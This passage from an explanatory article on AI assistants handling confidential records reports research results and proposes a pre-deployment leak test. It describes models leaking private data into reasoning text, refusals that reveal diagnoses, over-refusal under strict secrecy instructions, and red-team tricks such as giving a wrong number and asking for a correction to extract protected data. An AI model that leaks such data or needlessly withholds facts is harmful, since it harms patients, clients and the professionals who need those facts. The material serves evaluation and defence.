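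The researchers invented 105 clinical and office documents and 24 people who might ask for them, making 2,520 possible requests. The software followed the written policy on every one. When AI models wrote the labels instead, they put 78% to 86% of documents in the right sensitivity category, but reproduced the exact list of permitted roles for 23% to 80%. Depending on the model, the software then released between 9 and 64 documents it should have refused, and refused between 26 and 100 it should have released.

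Models also labeled the same documents inconsistently. When the researchers ran each model five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. Neither larger models nor majority votes reliably solved the problem. The researchers say this happens because a document's contents alone can't determine who should read it.

Only one person wrote the reference labels, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. But the inconsistency doesn't depend on those labels, and court rulings give further evidence. On 214 HIPAA cases, the most accurate model matched the court 88% of the time but approved 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

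The three approaches put the work, and the mistakes, in different places:

| | Training the model | AirGapAgent | Privacy Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Whoever labels the training examples | The user gives a general instruction, and a model applies it | An accountable person or body |
| Main cost | Examples, annotators and training | Extra model calls for each task | Staff time to label documents and keep assignments current |
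| Typical failure | The model misjudges a message | The selector drops a needed fact, or passes on too much when the task is vague | A label is wrong or out of date |
| Finest thing it can withhold | A word | A fact in a tidy list | A whole document |
| Can an outsider talk it round? | Yes, sometimes | Not into releasing what the selector held back | No |

The law firm could use a check like Privacy Conductor's to close Birch's folder, a selector for structured records such as contact details, and a well-trained model to write the letter. An operator that can't retrain its model can add a separate check to an existing agent. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes both one such module, PrivacyChecker, and Lan and colleagues' training.

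### Longer reasoning and leaks in the reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning can take into account who the recipient is, but it is also a second text that may contain the secret.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) forced three models to lengthen their reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The models then kept private facts out of their answers about 10 percentage points more often on average. However, two of them also shared fewer of the facts they should have shared, and private data appeared in the reasoning about 12 percentage points more often. The extra reasoning seems to have made the models more reluctant to share anything, rather than better at judging which facts to share.

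Gains elsewhere have been modest. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), reasoning lowered the leak rate in final answers from 89.4% to 81.4% across four models. After training by Lan and colleagues, models already specialised in step-by-step reasoning did worse than the ordinary models they came from, perhaps because the specialised ones had practised mainly on science and code. The subjects a model learns to reason about seem to matter more than the length of its reasoning.

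Telling a model to keep private data out of its reasoning has little effect. Green and colleagues told models to reason with placeholders such as "<age>" instead of real values, but most did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, found that models often withheld a record from the answer but copied it into the reasoning, and that telling them not to made no significant difference. A summary of the reasoning may be no safer. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave a password to someone who shouldn't have it, but often included it in the reasoning summary that Google's API returns. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) proposes training models to follow instructions while they reason, using examples unrelated to privacy,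 such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein.

The harm such text does depends on who reads it. If only the partner can see the assistant's reasoning, a mention of chemotherapy there reveals nothing new. The mention becomes a leak if the firm's client website displays the reasoning, a shared log stores it, or the software carries it into a later conversation. An operator should therefore give the reasoning the same access limits as the files the model has read.

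Reasoning can also make a refusal more revealing. When Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether people in a set of invented records had a mental health diagnosis, it refused for 75% of those who had one and 25% of those who didn't. The model had checked the record before deciding whether to refuse. If half the people had such a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability that a given person had one from 50% to 75%.

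### New professions and other cultures

Training teaches a model the norms of whoever supplied the examples, which in Lan and colleagues' work was GPT-4. AirGapAgent's standard instruction is based on what suits "a US English speaker in North America". Gains on outside benchmarks show that discretion carries over to new tasks and formats, but those benchmarks mostly cover everyday messages, and none tests a profession's own rules.

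Professional rules sometimes require more secrecy than everyday judgment suggests, and sometimes more disclosure. Most people would see no harm in mentioning a public record such as the 2019 judgment against Arden, but the firm is not allowed to volunteer it to Corbin. Someone trained on ordinary emails might cut a patient's history down to the current complaint, but a doctor taking over the treatment may need all of it. Huang and colleagues deliberately left out cases where the law requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application. An agent that has learned only to protect its principal could do real damage in such cases.

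Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, train models to comply with established legal standards instead of popular opinion. Legal standards suit a hospital better, though they still leave some decisions to the hospital. Otroshi Shahreza tested requests in six languages and found that the Swiss model Apertus would disclose a protected number in all of them when someone gave a wrong number and asked for a correction. The weakness therefore isn't limited to English, but this result doesn't show whether a model knows what a Swiss patient expects.

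It seems wisest to train the model in general habits, such as asking who the recipient is and what they need, and to supply a firm's local rules when the model runs. The firm can then correct a rule without waiting for the provider to train a new model.

### A test before deployment

Before giving an assistant real files, a hospital or law firm can test it on the kind of work the organization does. The test requires a copy of the organization's systems filled with invented records and a few days of professionals' time.

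The testers first plant marker secrets, which are invented facts that appear nowhere else. Some should have an obvious form, such as an account number, and others should look like ordinary business information, because models protect the second kind less well. A program can search for the exact words, but someone also has to look for paraphrases.

Each marker then needs two matched tasks, one in which the recipient needs the fact and one in which they don't:

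| Planted fact | Recipient needs it | Recipient doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's latex allergy | A note to the surgical team | A query to the billing office |
| A patient's past depression | A referral to a psychiatrist | A letter confirming an eye test |
| The most a client will pay to settle | A briefing for the lawyer who will negotiate | A letter to the other side about dates |
| A witness's illness | An application to postpone on medical grounds, with her consent | A request to the other side for a later date |

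Two professionals should agree on the right answers beforehand. For some of the planted facts, the testers should also make a second record that differs only in that fact, as Otroshi Shahreza did. If the fact is an allergy, for example, the assistant is leaking it if its query to the billing office changes whenever the allergy does, or if it refuses only when there is an allergy, even though no message states the allergy.

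Testers should run every task at least ten times, since a model may not leak the same facts each time. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes the finding from CIMemories that models leak different facts in response to identical prompts. Testers should search the assistant's queries, reasoning, stored notes and logs as well as its messages. Someone should also play an outsider who keeps asking, offers a plausible excuse, or states a wrong value and asks for a correction.

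Leaks and needless refusals need separate counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital runs 50 pairs of tasks ten times each:

| Version | Leaks, out of 500 runs where the recipient didn't need the fact | Refusals or missing facts, out of 500 runs where they did |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 60 (12%) | 10 (2%) |
| With a strict secrecy instruction | 15 (3%) | 140 (28%) |
| With limits on retrieval and a short instruction | 10 (2%) | 30 (6%) |
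| Refuses everything | 0 | 500 (100%) |

The strict instruction has an overall error rate of 15.5%, but that figure alone doesn't show that most of its errors withhold information surgeons need. Before the test, the hospital should decide how many errors of each kind it will accept, allowing fewer missing allergies than missing appointment times.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, and adding new tasks reduces that doubt more than rerunning the same ones. If none of 50 tasks produces a leak, and they are a fair sample of the hospital's work, up to about 6% of its tasks could still produce leaks. For the first few months, a person should read what the assistant sends outside the hospital, and staff should turn every leak or needless refusal they find into a new pair of test tasks.
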